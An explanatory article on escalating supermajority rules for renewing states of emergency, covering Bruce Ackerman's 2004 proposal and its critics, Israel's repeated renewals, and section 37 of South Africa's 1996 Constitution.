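# Escalating supermajority requirements for renewing states of emergency

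## What is an escalating supermajority requirement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Under an escalating supermajority requirement, a legislature can approve a state of emergency by a simple majority but needs a larger majority each time it votes to extend the emergency. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the fullest version in 2004, and South Africa has a two-step version in section 37 of its 1996 Constitution.

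Suppose that a bomb attack kills several hundred people in a country whose parliament has 100 members. The government asks for power to detain suspects without charge, and parliament agrees by 88 votes to 12, far more than the bare majority the law requires. That approval lasts two months. The government then asks for two more months, which requires 60 votes, and gets 71. When it asks again two months later, the threshold has risen to 70. Only 66 members vote in favour, so the emergency ends, although nearly two-thirds of parliament wanted to continue it. The 34 members who declined to extend the emergency were enough to end it, without having to win a vote to stop it.

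A state of emergency is a legal condition that a government or legislature declares in a crisis. While it lasts, the government may use powers or limit rights beyond what ordinary law allows. A sunset is a date on which a power expires unless someone renews it. A renewal, which many laws call an extension, is a decision to continue an emergency that would otherwise lapse.

A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast, and an absolute majority is more than half of all members, whether or not they vote. A supermajority is a required share above one half, such as 60 per cent or two-thirds. A flat supermajority requirement keeps the same share at every vote. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, called a requirement that rises with successive renewals a "supermajoritarian escalator", or escalator for short. His schedule climbs from a simple majority to 80 per cent, though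 when he restated the idea in The American Prospect he added that he had no stake in the particular details. The essential parts are the rising share and the sunset, because without an expiry date there would be no renewal votes.

### Easy to declare, hard to end

Legislatures tend to grant emergency powers when fear is greatest and opposition is most awkward. Ackerman points out that a war between states ends with a surrender or a treaty, but a struggle against terrorism has no such clear end. Much the same is true of an epidemic that fades over many months. To end the powers, somebody has to judge that the danger has passed, and will take the blame if it has not.

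In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson describes an "exit problem": constitutions specify who may declare an emergency, when and how, but contain far less detail about how it must end. France declared a 12-day emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks and kept renewing it until 2017. In the United States, presidents now routinely renew emergencies under the National Emergencies Act.

The usual remedy is a sunset, which ends an emergency unless its supporters gather enough votes to renew it. Without a sunset, the emergency continues until its opponents can muster the votes to revoke it, so absences, distractions and crowded timetables help to prolong it. Ackerman regards frequent renewal votes as a first line of defence, because each marks the emergency as provisional and forces politicians and the press to ask again whether the country needs it.

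He doubts that such votes are enough if they require only a simple majority, for two reasons. First, the harm to individuals grows with time. Six months of detention without the normal evidence disrupts a life far more than a week does, so later renewals need a stronger justification. Second, each approval makes the next one seem more ordinary, until people no longer see these powers as reserved for extraordinary crises. A further reason applies in parliamentary systems, where the prime minister usually commands a majority already, so the government's own supporters can renew its powers by a simple majority.

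### Israel's renewals

Israel, for example, has been in a continuous state of emergency since its foundation in 1948, as the Israel Democracy Institute's *Operation Rising Lion* (2025) explains. While the emergency lasts, ministers can make emergency regulations that override statutes and even raise taxes. These regulations are usually valid for three months and can be extended. Governments have used them for matters far removed from defence, including to house immigrants from the former Soviet Union quickly in the early 1990s. The Supreme Court has ruled that ministers may not use such regulations where parliament could pass a law quickly and in an orderly fashion, but the ruling does not end the state of emergency.

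Section 38 of Basic Law: The Government, one of the laws that serve as Israel's constitution, governs states of emergency. In the official English version from the Knesset, Israel's 120-member parliament, a declaration may last no longer than a year. The Knesset may repeat it any number of times and may revoke it at any time. Israel has no rule that makes the seventieth year of an emergency harder to approve than the first.

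On the night of 23 December 2024, the Knesset extended Israel's state of emergency for another year. Twenty-nine members voted for the extension, seven voted against, two abstained and the other 82 were absent, according to JNS's *Israel’s state of emergency extended for a year*. Shortly afterwards, the Knesset voted 62 to 52 to expand the wartime budget, as The Times of Israel's *Knesset approves 2024 budget expansion to pay for wartime costs* records. At least 76 of the 82 members who missed the emergency vote must therefore have been available to vote on the budget, and they evidently did not think the extension needed their votes.

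Israel was at war in December 2024, and a legislature that had debated the matter for a week might well have reached the same result, so all this does not prove abuse. The renewals were not wholly automatic either, since the previous one, in May 2024, had run for only six months. Ackerman cites Israel as a country where a simple majority can renew indefinitely, but he meant his proposal for countries where attacks are occasional. He does not think constitutional design could restrain a government facing an intense uprising for years. Still, the thin attendance and the housing regulations are hard to explain by the threat alone, and they look like signs of the habit he was worried about.

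Israel's emergency is also hard to end because the validity of many ordinary laws depends on the declaration, as the Minerva Center's *Emergency Laws and Regulations in Israel* (2016) notes. Adalah's *Basic Law*, a summary by an Israeli human rights organisation, puts the number of such laws and orders in the dozens. If the declaration lapsed, they would lose their legal basis along with the emergency powers, so a legislator who thinks the emergency unjustified may still vote to renew it. An escalating supermajority requirement would not solve this problem and might make it more dangerous, since a minority could block renewal before anyone had written replacement laws. A country in this position would first need to give the dependent laws a permanent legal basis.

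### Votes cast, members present, or all members

The December 2024 vote also shows why the law needs to specify what a threshold is a percentage of. Under section 25 of Basic Law: The Knesset, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Basic Laws of Israel*, the Knesset decides by a majority of those voting, and abstentions do not count. Section 24 allows it to decide with any number of members present. The 29 supporters therefore made up 81 per cent of the 36 votes cast. That would have met the 80 per cent threshold at the top of Ackerman's schedule, even though fewer than a quarter of the Knesset's members voted in favour.

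If the two abstainers count as present, the share drops to 76 per cent of 38 members, which is enough for a 70 per cent threshold but not for an 80 per cent one. Those 29 votes are 24 per cent of all 120 members, far below the 61 votes needed for an absolute majority.

Members would behave differently under a different rule. If the extension had needed 61 votes, the government would have called its members in to vote. The budget received 62 votes, split largely along party lines, which suggests that the government could have reached 61 without outside support. A threshold of 60 per cent of all members would have required 72 votes, so the governing parties would have needed about ten supporters from elsewhere. They might have found them easily enough in wartime, but they would have had to ask for their support and presumably answer some questions first.

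Section 38 uses both methods. If ministers declare an emergency because the Knesset cannot meet in time, their declaration lapses after seven days unless a majority of all members (61 votes) approves it. The Knesset's own declarations, including the annual repetitions, need only more votes for than against. The stricter rule for ministers is sensible, because ministers acting alone need closer checking than a parliament does. But the effect is odd, because an emergency that has lasted for decades can be extended with fewer votes than a week-old one may need.

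When the required majority is a share of all members, rather than of those voting, every absence works like a vote against renewal. This removes any advantage in holding the vote late at night or at short notice, and opponents do not need to attend. But in the crises that emergency laws exist for, such as an attack or an epidemic, members may be kept away, and a renewal that most members favour could fail because too few are present. Ackerman therefore wants special arrangements for a legislature that cannot assemble, and mentions Germany's Basic Law, which lets a joint committee drawn from both chambers stand in for them.

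### Four ways to bring an emergency to an end

The table compares four designs for a legislature of 100 members, assuming all of them vote. In this example, the flat supermajority is 60 per cent, and the escalating requirement rises from 60 to 70 and then 80 per cent.

| Design | If the legislature does nothing | Who must act for the emergency to end |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | The emergency continues | The government must withdraw it, or 51 members must vote to revoke it |
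| Expiry, with renewal by simple majority | The emergency ends | No one; if supporters seek renewal, 50 members must refuse |
| Expiry, with renewal by a flat supermajority | The emergency ends | No one; if supporters seek renewal, 41 members must refuse |
| Expiry, with an escalator | The emergency ends | No one; if supporters seek renewal, 41 members must refuse at the first renewal, 31 at the second and 21 at the third |

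Moving from the top row to the next changes who has to take the initiative, but it barely changes the number of opponents needed to end the emergency, which falls from 51 to 50. This matters a lot when the legislature is busy or divided, but little when a disciplined majority wants the emergency to continue and has the votes to renew it every time.

A flat supermajority requirement partly solves the problem of a disciplined majority, but the same threshold has to apply to every vote. In a 100-member legislature, a threshold of 80 per cent from the outset would let 21 members deny the government its powers in the week of an attack, when people may die because of a delay. If the threshold is 60 per cent, a government with 60 dependable votes never has to persuade anyone else, even in the fifth year. An escalating requirement avoids this choice by starting with a low threshold, while the need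 is urgent and the facts are unclear, and raising it once there has been time to pass ordinary legislation.

A stricter rule would forbid renewal altogether. The Roman Republic came close to this by limiting its dictators, officials who held emergency powers, to a maximum of six months. Ackerman reports that Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries and that none overstayed. Under an escalating requirement, 80 members out of 100 can still keep renewing an emergency for as long as they agree that it is necessary.

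The requirement therefore works only if legislators agree to renew an emergency when they should. The threshold rises with time, whether or not the danger has passed, and an epidemic may well be at its worst in the seventh month. Ackerman argues that modern societies are too fragmented to sustain 80 per cent support indefinitely unless terrorists keep striking with devastating effect, in which case enough legislators will vote to renew. His argument assumes that a real and continuing danger will persuade nearly all legislators but a doubtful one will not.

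### The blocking minority

The figures in the table come from a simple formula. Let *N* be the number of members and *q* the required share of all members. The votes needed for renewal are *qN*, rounded up to a whole number, which mathematicians write ⌈*qN*⌉. The blocking minority *B*, the smallest number of members who can defeat a renewal by withholding their votes, is then

*B* = *N* − ⌈*qN*⌉ + 1

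In a 100-member legislature with a 60 per cent requirement, renewal needs 60 votes. It can still pass if 40 members withhold their votes, but not if 41 do, so the smallest blocking minority is 100 − 60 + 1, or 41. At 70 per cent the blocking minority falls to 31, and at 80 per cent to 21. Fractions are rounded up. Two-thirds of 100 is 66.67, so renewal needs 67 votes and 34 members can block it. In a chamber of 120, the size of the Knesset, the 60, 70 and 80 per cent steps would require 72, 84 and 96 votes, and the blocking minorities would be 49, 37 and 25.

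The formula holds only where the law counts all members. If it counts votes cast, the number needed to block a renewal depends on how many members vote. With 29 members in favour, as in December 2024, it would have taken eight votes against to block a renewal at 80 per cent.

A government with 65 of 100 seats faces at most 35 opponents if its own members stay loyal. Those 35 are too few to form a blocking minority at the first renewal, when blocking takes 41 refusals, but they are enough at the second, when it takes 31. From then on, the government has to bargain with them. At the third renewal, 14 of the 35 could side with the government and the remaining 21 would still be enough to end the emergency.

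## How does Bruce Ackerman's proposal work, step by step?

When Ackerman published his proposal in early 2004, the United States was holding Jose Padilla, a US citizen, in a military prison without trial. President George W. Bush claimed the power to keep him there indefinitely as an "enemy combatant" in a war on terrorism. Ackerman thought this stretched the idea of war much too far. But he also thought that no government could rely on ordinary criminal procedure alone after an attack like that of 11 September 2001, and that civil libertarians who insisted on it would lose the argument. So he proposed that the government could detain suspects on weaker evidence than the criminal law normally requires, but would have to win ever larger majorities to keep that power.

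Ackerman gives two reasons for the detention power. After a large attack, people doubt that the state can protect them and need to see it act. The arrests may also catch a few people preparing a second attack, though they will certainly catch many who are not. *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman 2004), his reply to critics later that year, adds other powers that an emergency might bring, such as curfews, evacuations, border controls and checkpoints around reservoirs.

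A country could write the scheme into its constitution. For the United States, where the constitution is very hard to amend, Ackerman suggested a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets lasting procedures for using a type of government power.

### The timetable

The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks at most if it is not. This gives members just enough time to assemble and debate. The emergency then lapses unless a majority approves it, and that approval lasts two or three months. The first renewal requires a 60 per cent majority and lasts two months, the next requires 70 per cent and lasts another two, and every later renewal requires 80 per cent.

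Suppose that terrorists attack on 1 March, that the government declares an emergency the same day, and that a legislature of 100 members is sitting. If the first approval lasts two months and every vote takes place on the last possible day, the dates are these:

| Date | Decision | Votes needed | Refusals that end the emergency | If it passes, the emergency runs until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The executive declares an emergency | None | None | 8 March |
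| 8 March | First approval | 51 | 50 | 8 May |
| 8 May | First renewal | 60 | 41 | 8 July |
| 8 July | Second renewal | 70 | 31 | 8 September |
| 8 September | Third renewal | 80 | 21 | 8 November |
| 8 November, and every two months after that | Later renewals | 80 | 21 | Two months later |

If members have to return from a recess, every vote could take place a week later. If the first approval lasts three months, the first vote requiring 80 per cent approval moves to 8 October.

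The percentages in the table are shares of all members, not just of those voting. Ackerman does not say this explicitly, and in his examples every member votes. But he writes that 21 per cent of the legislature could end an emergency at the top step, which suggests that he had all members in mind. In a country with two chambers, both would have to reach the threshold to renew the emergency. In the United States, 21 of the 100 senators could therefore end an emergency at that step, however the House of Representatives voted.

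A shorter limit applies to each person in detention. Within 45 to 60 days, prosecutors must show a judge hard evidence against the suspect or release him. The police may not then use the emergency power to arrest him again, even if the emergency continues for months.

This limit weakens Ackerman's argument that later renewals need more support because long detention does more harm. Under his rules, nobody would spend six months in detention on emergency evidence. Each renewal would still increase the number of people who have been detained and prolong the risk of detention for everyone else, which is a different reason to require more support.

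### An attack, not a threat

Ackerman suggests wording that would let the executive declare an emergency only after an actual terrorist attack that kills large numbers of civilians and threatens to lead to more. Some colleagues urged him to set a minimum death toll, such as 1,000, but he preferred to leave the threshold to political judgement because a president who declared an emergency without good cause would face a vote within days.

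Ackerman rejects the looser test of a "clear and present danger". Security services tell political leaders about threats every day and have no reason to play them down, so a leader who wanted an emergency could always find a report to justify it. The reports are also secret, so hardly anyone else could judge them. He had in mind the Indian emergency of the 1970s, which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared after a court had found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing, although there had been no catastrophe.

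The American constitutional scholars Tribe and Gudridge (2004) attacked this part of the scheme in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They argued that if extra surveillance and detention can prevent attacks, a government needs them on 10 September even more than on 12 September. Ackerman replied that panic comes from not knowing what will happen next. He argued that after a long time without a major attack, officials and citizens can weigh the risk more soberly, and ordinary law should be enough.

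Tribe and Gudridge also doubted that the legal test for declaring an emergency would exclude smaller attacks. They imagined an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people, and asked which politician would tell the victims' families that it was not serious enough to count as an emergency. This objection is harder to meet, because the first approval needs only 51 votes and comes when refusal is most awkward. Ackerman had admitted that officials would be tempted to use emergency powers for middling crises. His best answer is that a weak case becomes harder to make each time, because a government that stretched the legal test to win the first vote must defend that stretch to a larger share of the legislature two months later.

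### Declaring a new emergency after the old one ends

If the government loses the vote on 8 September, it could, without a further rule, declare a new emergency on 9 September and need only 51 votes to approve it. Ackerman deals with this in a footnote, through a de-escalation rule. After an emergency expires, the majority needed for a new one starts at the level the old one had reached, then falls on the same timetable.

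In the example, a new emergency would need 80 votes from 8 September, 70 from 8 November and 60 from 8 January. A simple majority would be enough again only from 8 March, a year after the first approval.

The two-sentence footnote leaves some gaps that anyone drafting the rule would have to fill. Ackerman does not say whether the executive could still act alone for the first week of a new emergency. If it could, a government might follow every defeat with another seven days of emergency powers. He also does not say what majority the first renewal of a new emergency would need. If a legislature approves a new emergency in December by 70 votes, the first renewal might require 80 votes, or 70, or the usual 60.

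The rule also makes it harder to use emergency powers against a new, unrelated threat. If a different group carried out a large attack in October, the government would still need 80 votes. It would probably get them after an attack on the scale of 11 September, but it might not after a smaller one, and it would then have to rely on ordinary law until the threshold fell.

### What the opposition gets to know

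Ackerman admits that the rising supermajority requirement gives the executive a motive for secrecy. A prime minister who needs opposition votes to renew the powers may be less able to survive bad headlines about wrongful arrests than one whose own party can renew them, and will be tempted to classify anything embarrassing.

Ackerman would put the opposition in charge of oversight by giving opposition parties most of the seats, and the chairs, on the committees that monitor the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair and the majority would choose one, so that it could keep out the most provocative candidates. In a presidential system, these seats and chairs would go to whichever party does not hold the presidency, even if that party controls the legislature, because the president commands the security services and therefore controls secret information.

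The executive would have to give the committees immediate access to all documents, and each committee would decide how much to publish. Before every renewal vote, the committees would report to the other members, in secret session if necessary. Ackerman expects them to handle the information sensibly, because opposition politicians have every reason to expose abuses but would not want voters to think they had helped terrorists. When the emergency ended, an inquiry, again with an opposition chair and majority, would have a year to publish a report on how the government had used its powers.

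Opposition control of committees was less unusual than it might sound to Americans. In 2003 the German chancellor's party chaired only nine of the 21 committees in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. But Ackerman knew of no established democracy that had taken serious steps to stop the executive from abusing its control of information in an emergency. The closest example he found was in Ethiopia's constitution, which provides for a board to publish the names of people arrested in an emergency and inspect their treatment.

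Ackerman would also forbid censorship, partly to protect the renewal votes. If the government could silence its critics, the opposition would want to end the emergency early just to be heard again, even if the danger was real. Tribe and Gudridge found it perverse to defend free speech as a way of helping an emergency continue. The argument is odd as a general defence of free speech but reasonable as a point about voting, because a minority with a veto should be able to use it on the merits, without having to bargain for its basic rights.

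### Courts and compensation

Under Ackerman's proposal, judges would leave the decision to declare an emergency to the legislature except in the most flagrant cases, because a serious hearing takes longer than the country can wait. During the emergency, judges would make sure that detainees see a lawyer and that nobody tortures them. Soon after each arrest, a prosecutor would have to tell a judge the grounds for it, though the suspect could not yet dispute them.

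The courts become essential at the end of the emergency. A popular president who wins 75 votes when the law requires 80 might declare that a small minority cannot be allowed to endanger the nation, and continue the emergency anyway. Judges could reject this by counting the votes, without a subtle argument about whether the danger had passed. Ackerman would also have the law order judges to immediately begin hearing habeas corpus petitions, in which prisoners ask a court to decide whether their detention is lawful. Every prison governor and police chief would then have to choose whether to obey the president or the court. Ackerman hopes that enough of them would choose the court, but he does not promise it.

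Under Ackerman's scheme, the government would pay innocent detainees for the time they lost, using money from the security services' budgets. This is partly a matter of fairness. At the time, 35 American states paid nothing to people imprisoned for crimes they did not commit, and the federal government paid at most $5,000, however long the sentence. Ackerman also wants to give the services a financial reason to find out quickly which of their prisoners are innocent. He concedes that an agency might expect the legislature to cover some of the bill, which would weaken this incentive.

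To avoid long delays, the government would pay every detainee and later reclaim the money from the guilty. The legal scholar David Cole objected in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that prosecutors could save money by convicting detainees of minor offences unrelated to terrorism. Ackerman agreed and limited repayment to detainees convicted of terrorist offences.

### What the rising majority is meant to achieve

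Part of the case for repeated votes holds however anyone behaves, because the powers lapse if no vote takes place. By contrast, the National Emergencies Act, the American framework statute of 1976, requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but when Ackerman wrote, neither house had ever done so, and the emergencies had continued anyway.

Ackerman predicted that the debates would be searching, and the timetable gives this some support. People arrested in the first days would have reached the end of their 60 days by the beginning of May, just before the first vote that requires 60 per cent. Ackerman expected released detainees to denounce their treatment, and members to hear their anger shortly before voting again. Tribe and Gudridge thought instead that after a few false alarms the public would see each new declaration as an empty political exercise,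 much like the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the American government was then issuing.

Ackerman also argues that the rising threshold makes it harder for a governing party to exploit an emergency in an election campaign by telling voters that patriots do not change leaders in a crisis. As the threshold rises, smaller and smaller opposition parties can block renewal. Even if they let the emergency continue, the government can no longer present itself as the country's only saviour, because it has had to rely on its opponents. The veto follows from the voting rule, but this effect on the campaign is a prediction about voters. The protection also arrives late, because the government needs nobody else's votes between 1 March and 8 May, when fear would help it most. A prime minister who could call an election in April would face little constraint. Ackerman says in a footnote that it makes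 sense to remove the power to dissolve parliament during an emergency. Without that addition, the argument is weak in countries where the government chooses the election date.

Ackerman also expects emergencies to be milder as well as shorter, because a president who will need a majority of 70 or 80 per cent within months has a reason to restrain his officials from the start. Where the targets of suspicion belong to a minority with real voting strength, renewal may require their representatives' votes. Ackerman thought this would matter more in Europe than in the United States, because Europe's Muslim and Arab populations were larger. These predictions depend on the oversight committees, since the need for opposition votes gives a president a reason to hide abuses as well as to avoid them.

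The argument about legislators is the most political of the five. Straight after an attack, a member who cares about civil liberties can safely vote for the emergency, since 51 others will pass it anyway, and his vote protects him from the charge of being soft on terrorism. Six months later, he can say that he has supported the president at two renewals, that the situation is now under control, and that the emergency has gone on long enough. In Ackerman's example, the vote is 79 to 21, and the emergency ends.

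This works only if enough members want to defect. As evidence, Ackerman used the American Civil Liberties Union's scorecard of how members of the House of Representatives voted on 15 civil liberties issues in the 2001–2002 Congress. These figures can be compared with the number of members needed to block a renewal in the 435-member House.

| Agreed with the ACLU on at least | Representatives |
|---|---|
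| 50 per cent of the issues | 198 |
| 60 per cent | 176 |
| 70 per cent | 150 |
| 80 per cent | 115 |

At the 80 per cent step, 88 refusals would end an emergency, so the 115 most consistent members would be more than enough. At the 70 per cent step, it would take 131 refusals, and the 150 members in the third row would be enough. But the same Congress had passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly extended police and surveillance powers, by overwhelming margins soon after the attacks. The scorecard shows that many members were willing to vote for civil liberties on the average issue. It is much weaker evidence of how they would vote on renewing an emergency, when another attack might follow and their opponents would blame them for it.

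Parliamentary systems differ, as Ackerman notes, because members usually vote as their party leaders tell them. The leaders of a few opposition parties would therefore decide the outcome, though they could use the same excuse for changing their minds. Tribe and Gudridge feared that doubters might go along with a growing consensus instead of resisting it.

Ackerman's last argument concerns judges, who he predicts will be timid after an attack and will read any unclear law in the government's favour. They then need some sign that it is time to return to normal. When the legislature refuses a renewal, even if only 21 members blocked it, the legislature takes responsibility for the decision, and judges can protect individual rights again without seeming to gamble with public safety.

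In his reply, Ackerman pointed to the Supreme Court's record in the 1950s. In 1951 the Court upheld the convictions of leading American Communists. It began to retreat only after December 1954, when the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy, the senator who led the hunt for Communists. Its main decisions limiting such prosecutions came in June 1957. This fits Ackerman's view that judges wait for politicians to act first, though one episode cannot prove it. His timetable also creates a problem, because judges must begin applying ordinary standards of evidence to the first detainees after 45 to 60 days, while the emergency is still running. That is shortly before the first renewal vote, which is the legislature's first chance to send judges a signal by refusing to renew. If judges are as timid as he believes, they may approve those early detentions with little scrutiny.

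### How far the proposal reaches

Ackerman designed the schedule for occasional terrorist attacks and left open whether it should apply in wartime, which he thought raised very different problems. His trigger excludes natural disasters and epidemics unless terrorists cause them. He expected less abuse in those cases, because nobody regards flood victims or the sick as political enemies, and he thought the law for such emergencies should aim above all at a fast response.

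Ackerman wanted constitutions to set different rules for different kinds of emergency, and took Canada's Emergencies Act as a model. The Act requires renewal every 30 days for threats to public order, which include terrorism, every 60 days for international emergencies, every 90 days for disasters and every 120 days for war. His one complaint was that Canada had not required a rising majority to renew terrorism emergencies.

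Ackerman was open to other numbers as well, writing that "almost any supermajoritarian escalator is better than the status quo." Anyone who finds his timetable too fast can use three-month periods, raise the threshold more slowly or stop below 80 per cent. With three-month periods throughout, the votes in the example would fall on 8 June, 8 September and 8 December, so the first vote at 80 per cent would come nine months after the first approval.

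In his reply to critics, Ackerman kept the original schedule but changed some of the related rules. Besides limiting repayment to convicted terrorists, he clarified that he had never meant to allow arrests without any evidence. He also said courts should look especially hard at any new powers that a legislature grants during an emergency. He accepted Cole's point that a president with sweeping powers under other laws would never bother to declare an emergency, and concluded that those laws must give the executive significantly less power.

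### Is six months a short time?

Ackerman predicted that his rule would end emergencies within "six or eight months", except in the most awful circumstances. This matches the timetable, in which the first two votes requiring an 80 per cent majority fall on 8 September and 8 November, 191 and 252 days into the emergency.

Tribe and Gudridge objected that hundreds of days is not a short time. They added that if serious attacks came every five years or so, six-month emergencies would take up so much of the period that they would hardly be exceptional. On the dates above, the country would be under emergency powers for 10 to 14 per cent of the time.

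Ackerman never answered this directly. He came closest when he compared his timetable with what happens when a country relies on courts alone. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Congress compensated the survivors only in 1988, and the Court had still not formally overruled its decision when Ackerman wrote. Six months is short by comparison, but that does not show that a government needs six months, and a rising majority does not require two-month intervals. With Canada's 30-day periods, the 80 per cent vote in the example would come in early June. A country that shares Tribe and Gudridge's worry could keep the rising majorities and shorten the intervals between votes.

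They also questioned whether the months after an attack are especially dangerous. They accepted that more attacks might follow within hours, but noted that police already have wide powers then, and saw no sign that the following months were riskier than any others. Ackerman replied that a competent terrorist group will plan several attacks before it carries out the first, since moving people and weapons is much harder once the country is on alert. He gave the example of Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and planned to follow it by blowing up eleven airliners. He added that the security services are in confusion after an attack and cannot sort the few dangerous suspects from the many harmless ones within hours. If courts applied ordinary standards at once, they might release the dangerous ones.

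That is a fair argument for holding suspects for some weeks, but it does little to explain why an emergency might still be needed in its fifth or sixth month, when the services have had time to recover. The attacks of 11 September, which prompted the debate, also give Ackerman little support. Newspapers reported that American intelligence agencies expected a second strike, but none had come by 2004, and he acknowledged that he could not tell why without secret information.

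Tribe and Gudridge's deeper objection to the timetable was that the most effective measures against terrorism were probably dull and permanent, such as better ways of translating, processing and sharing intelligence. A state might therefore need "narrow but constant power", whereas Ackerman offered broad power for a short time. The two ideas are easier to combine than either side suggests. Ackerman's scheme allows permanent laws as long as they are clearly weaker than the emergency powers, so routine intelligence work could continue under ordinary law while mass detention remained temporary. Ackerman called surveillance a hard case, since it can be both routine and sweeping. He suggested that, once the emergency ended, agencies might have to delete what they had collected, but admitted that this was only a partial solution.

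A fixed timetable might also help terrorists, who could read the law and wait for the powers to expire. Ackerman answered that terrorists would know how many votes each renewal needed, but not whether the government would get them. He also doubted that they plan around statutes.

Cole objected, as Ackerman reports, that different powers need different time limits. Ackerman granted that this might well be right in principle and gave an example. After an attack on a city's water supply, the government might spend heavily on checkpoints around reservoirs across the country, and much of that money would be wasted if the emergency ended two months later. He still insisted on a single vote on the whole package, because it concentrates public attention and makes it obvious who is responsible. If members could extend some powers and end others, few voters could follow what they had done, and the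 security agencies could lobby quietly for the powers they most wanted to keep.

Ackerman is probably right that a dozen separate votes would be harder to follow than one. But he does not discuss how a single vote forces a member who wants to keep the checkpoints and stop the arrests to accept both or neither. Support for a popular power can therefore keep an unpopular one in force. Members of the Knesset face a similar choice each year, because ending the state of emergency would also end the ordinary laws that depend on it.

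## What did South Africa write into its 1996 Constitution?

South Africa wrote a rising majority requirement into its constitution eight years before Ackerman published his proposal. Under section 37 of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1996), a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly, the 400-member lower house of parliament, extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all members (201 votes), and every later one needs 60 per cent (240 votes). Each extension may last up to three months, and the Assembly can grant any number of them.

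### The emergencies of the 1980s

Section 37 grew out of the last years of apartheid. President P. W. Botha declared an emergency in parts of the country in July 1985 and lifted it the following March. In June 1986 he declared a national one, during which the police detained tens of thousands of people without trial. The Public Safety Act of 1953 limited each declaration to a year, but the president could issue a new one when it expired, without a vote in parliament. The government did this every year until 1990.

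It also tried to stop judges from reviewing emergency measures. Grogan (1989), in *Emergency Law*, a doctoral thesis from the time of the national emergency, explains the devices that limited or removed the courts' power of review.

After the first democratic election, in 1994, the two houses of parliament sat together as a Constitutional Assembly to write a permanent constitution. The Assembly's 1995 *Report on States of Emergency* includes the parties' views on this clause. The African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that had won the election, wrote that the executive had used past emergencies to take power from the legislature and the judiciary. It wanted the constitution to set out in detail how a government could declare an emergency and what it could do during one. The other parties agreed that the law should strictly control emergencies, and argued mainly about which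 rights to protect.

### Declaring an emergency and voting to extend it

A declaration is allowed only if war, invasion, general insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens "the life of the nation" and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. The quoted phrase comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The interim constitution of 1993 had referred only to threats to the security of the Republic, and the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), a small rival of the ANC, asked for the treaty's wording.

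These causes go far beyond the terrorist attacks Ackerman had in mind, but the condition about peace and order narrows them. An epidemic can kill many people without causing disorder, and a government that declared an emergency for one would have to explain what order it was restoring.

Section 37 does not require parliament to approve the first 21 days of an emergency, although Ackerman writes in a footnote that a simple majority must do so. An Act of 1997 lets the President make the declaration alone. The Assembly first votes on what the Constitution calls the first extension, which is equivalent to the first approval in Ackerman's scheme. A South African president can therefore use emergency powers for three weeks without anyone's consent, compared with one or two weeks under Ackerman's scheme.

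Suppose the President declares an emergency on 1 March and the Assembly always votes on the last possible day, for the longest possible period. The votes fall on 22 March, 22 June and 22 September, and the government needs 201, 240 and 240 votes. Under Ackerman's timetable, the same government would need 240 votes by 8 May, 280 by 8 July and 320 by 8 September.

The percentages are shares of all the Assembly's members, so the 29 votes that extended Israel's emergency in December 2024 would fall far short in South Africa. The Assembly must also hold a public debate before each extension. Parliament's other house, which represents the provinces, does not vote on extensions, whereas Ackerman would require both houses to reach the threshold.

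### Courts, rights and detention

Any competent court may decide whether a declaration, an extension, or anything the government does under the emergency is valid. South African judges can examine whether the life of the nation is under threat, whereas Ackerman would have judges leave the decision to declare an emergency to politicians except in flagrant cases. The liberal Democratic Party supported the interim version of this arrangement because specific conditions give a court facts to test the government's case against.

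Emergency legislation may depart from the Bill of Rights only as far as the emergency strictly requires. It must comply with South Africa's obligations under international law, and the state must publish it in the official gazette as soon as reasonably possible. In 1995, the ANC had proposed the reference to international law and a duty of publicity.

Parliament and the government may not set aside section 37 itself, so an emergency law cannot lower the 60 per cent requirement. They also may not indemnify the state or its officials for unlawful acts, so a person tortured by the police during an emergency can still sue. Someone the police detain lawfully but by mistake has no claim under this clause, although Ackerman's scheme would compensate him.

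A table in section 37 lists the rights that survive an emergency. Human dignity and the right to life survive entirely, and most of the others survive in part:

| Right | What an emergency cannot remove | What it can restrict, if strictly necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Protection from unfair discrimination solely on grounds of race, colour, ethnic or social origin, sex, religion or language | Protection on other grounds, such as sexual orientation, age or disability |
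| Freedom and security of the person | Freedom from torture, cruel treatment and medical experiments without consent | The right not to face detention without trial |
| Freedom from forced service | Freedom from slavery and servitude | Freedom from forced labour |
| Fair trial | Most trial rights, including the presumption of innocence, and a detainee's right to challenge the detention in court | The right to a trial without unreasonable delay |

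Children also keep their protection from abuse and exploitative work, among other rights. The table omits freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and the right to vote. The Freedom Front, an Afrikaner party, had asked the drafters to protect speech and assembly and to consider protecting the vote. Its case is stronger when parliament votes on renewal because, as Ackerman argued, opponents whom the government has silenced may vote to end an emergency just to be heard again. A South African government could restrict the press between renewals if it could persuade a court that the emergency strictly required it.

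The rules on detention are stricter. The state must contact a relative or friend of the detainee as soon as reasonably possible, and within five days it must publish the detainee's name and place of detention. The detainee may choose a doctor and a lawyer and receive visits from both. Within ten days a court must review the detention, and it must release the detainee unless detention is still necessary to restore peace and order. The state must give written reasons at least two days before the hearing. If the court refuses release, the detainee can apply for another review after ten more days. After a release, the state cannot detain the same person on the same grounds unless it first shows a court good cause.

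Ten days is much sooner than the 45 to 60 that Ackerman would allow before prosecutors must produce hard evidence. But the court applies a looser test, because a judge may think it necessary to detain someone even when there is little evidence of a crime. Section 37 also sets no limit on the total length of detention, so a person could be held through several extensions of the emergency, losing a review every ten days or so. The Assembly's vote on each extension may then set the only firm end date.

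When the state detains foreigners because of an international armed conflict, international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies instead of these rules.

### What the 1997 Act adds

The Constitution allows a state of emergency to be declared only under an Act of Parliament. Under the interim constitution, Parliament had already passed the *State of Emergency Act, 1995*, which repealed the Public Safety Act of 1953. The *State of Emergency Act, 1997* replaced the 1995 Act.

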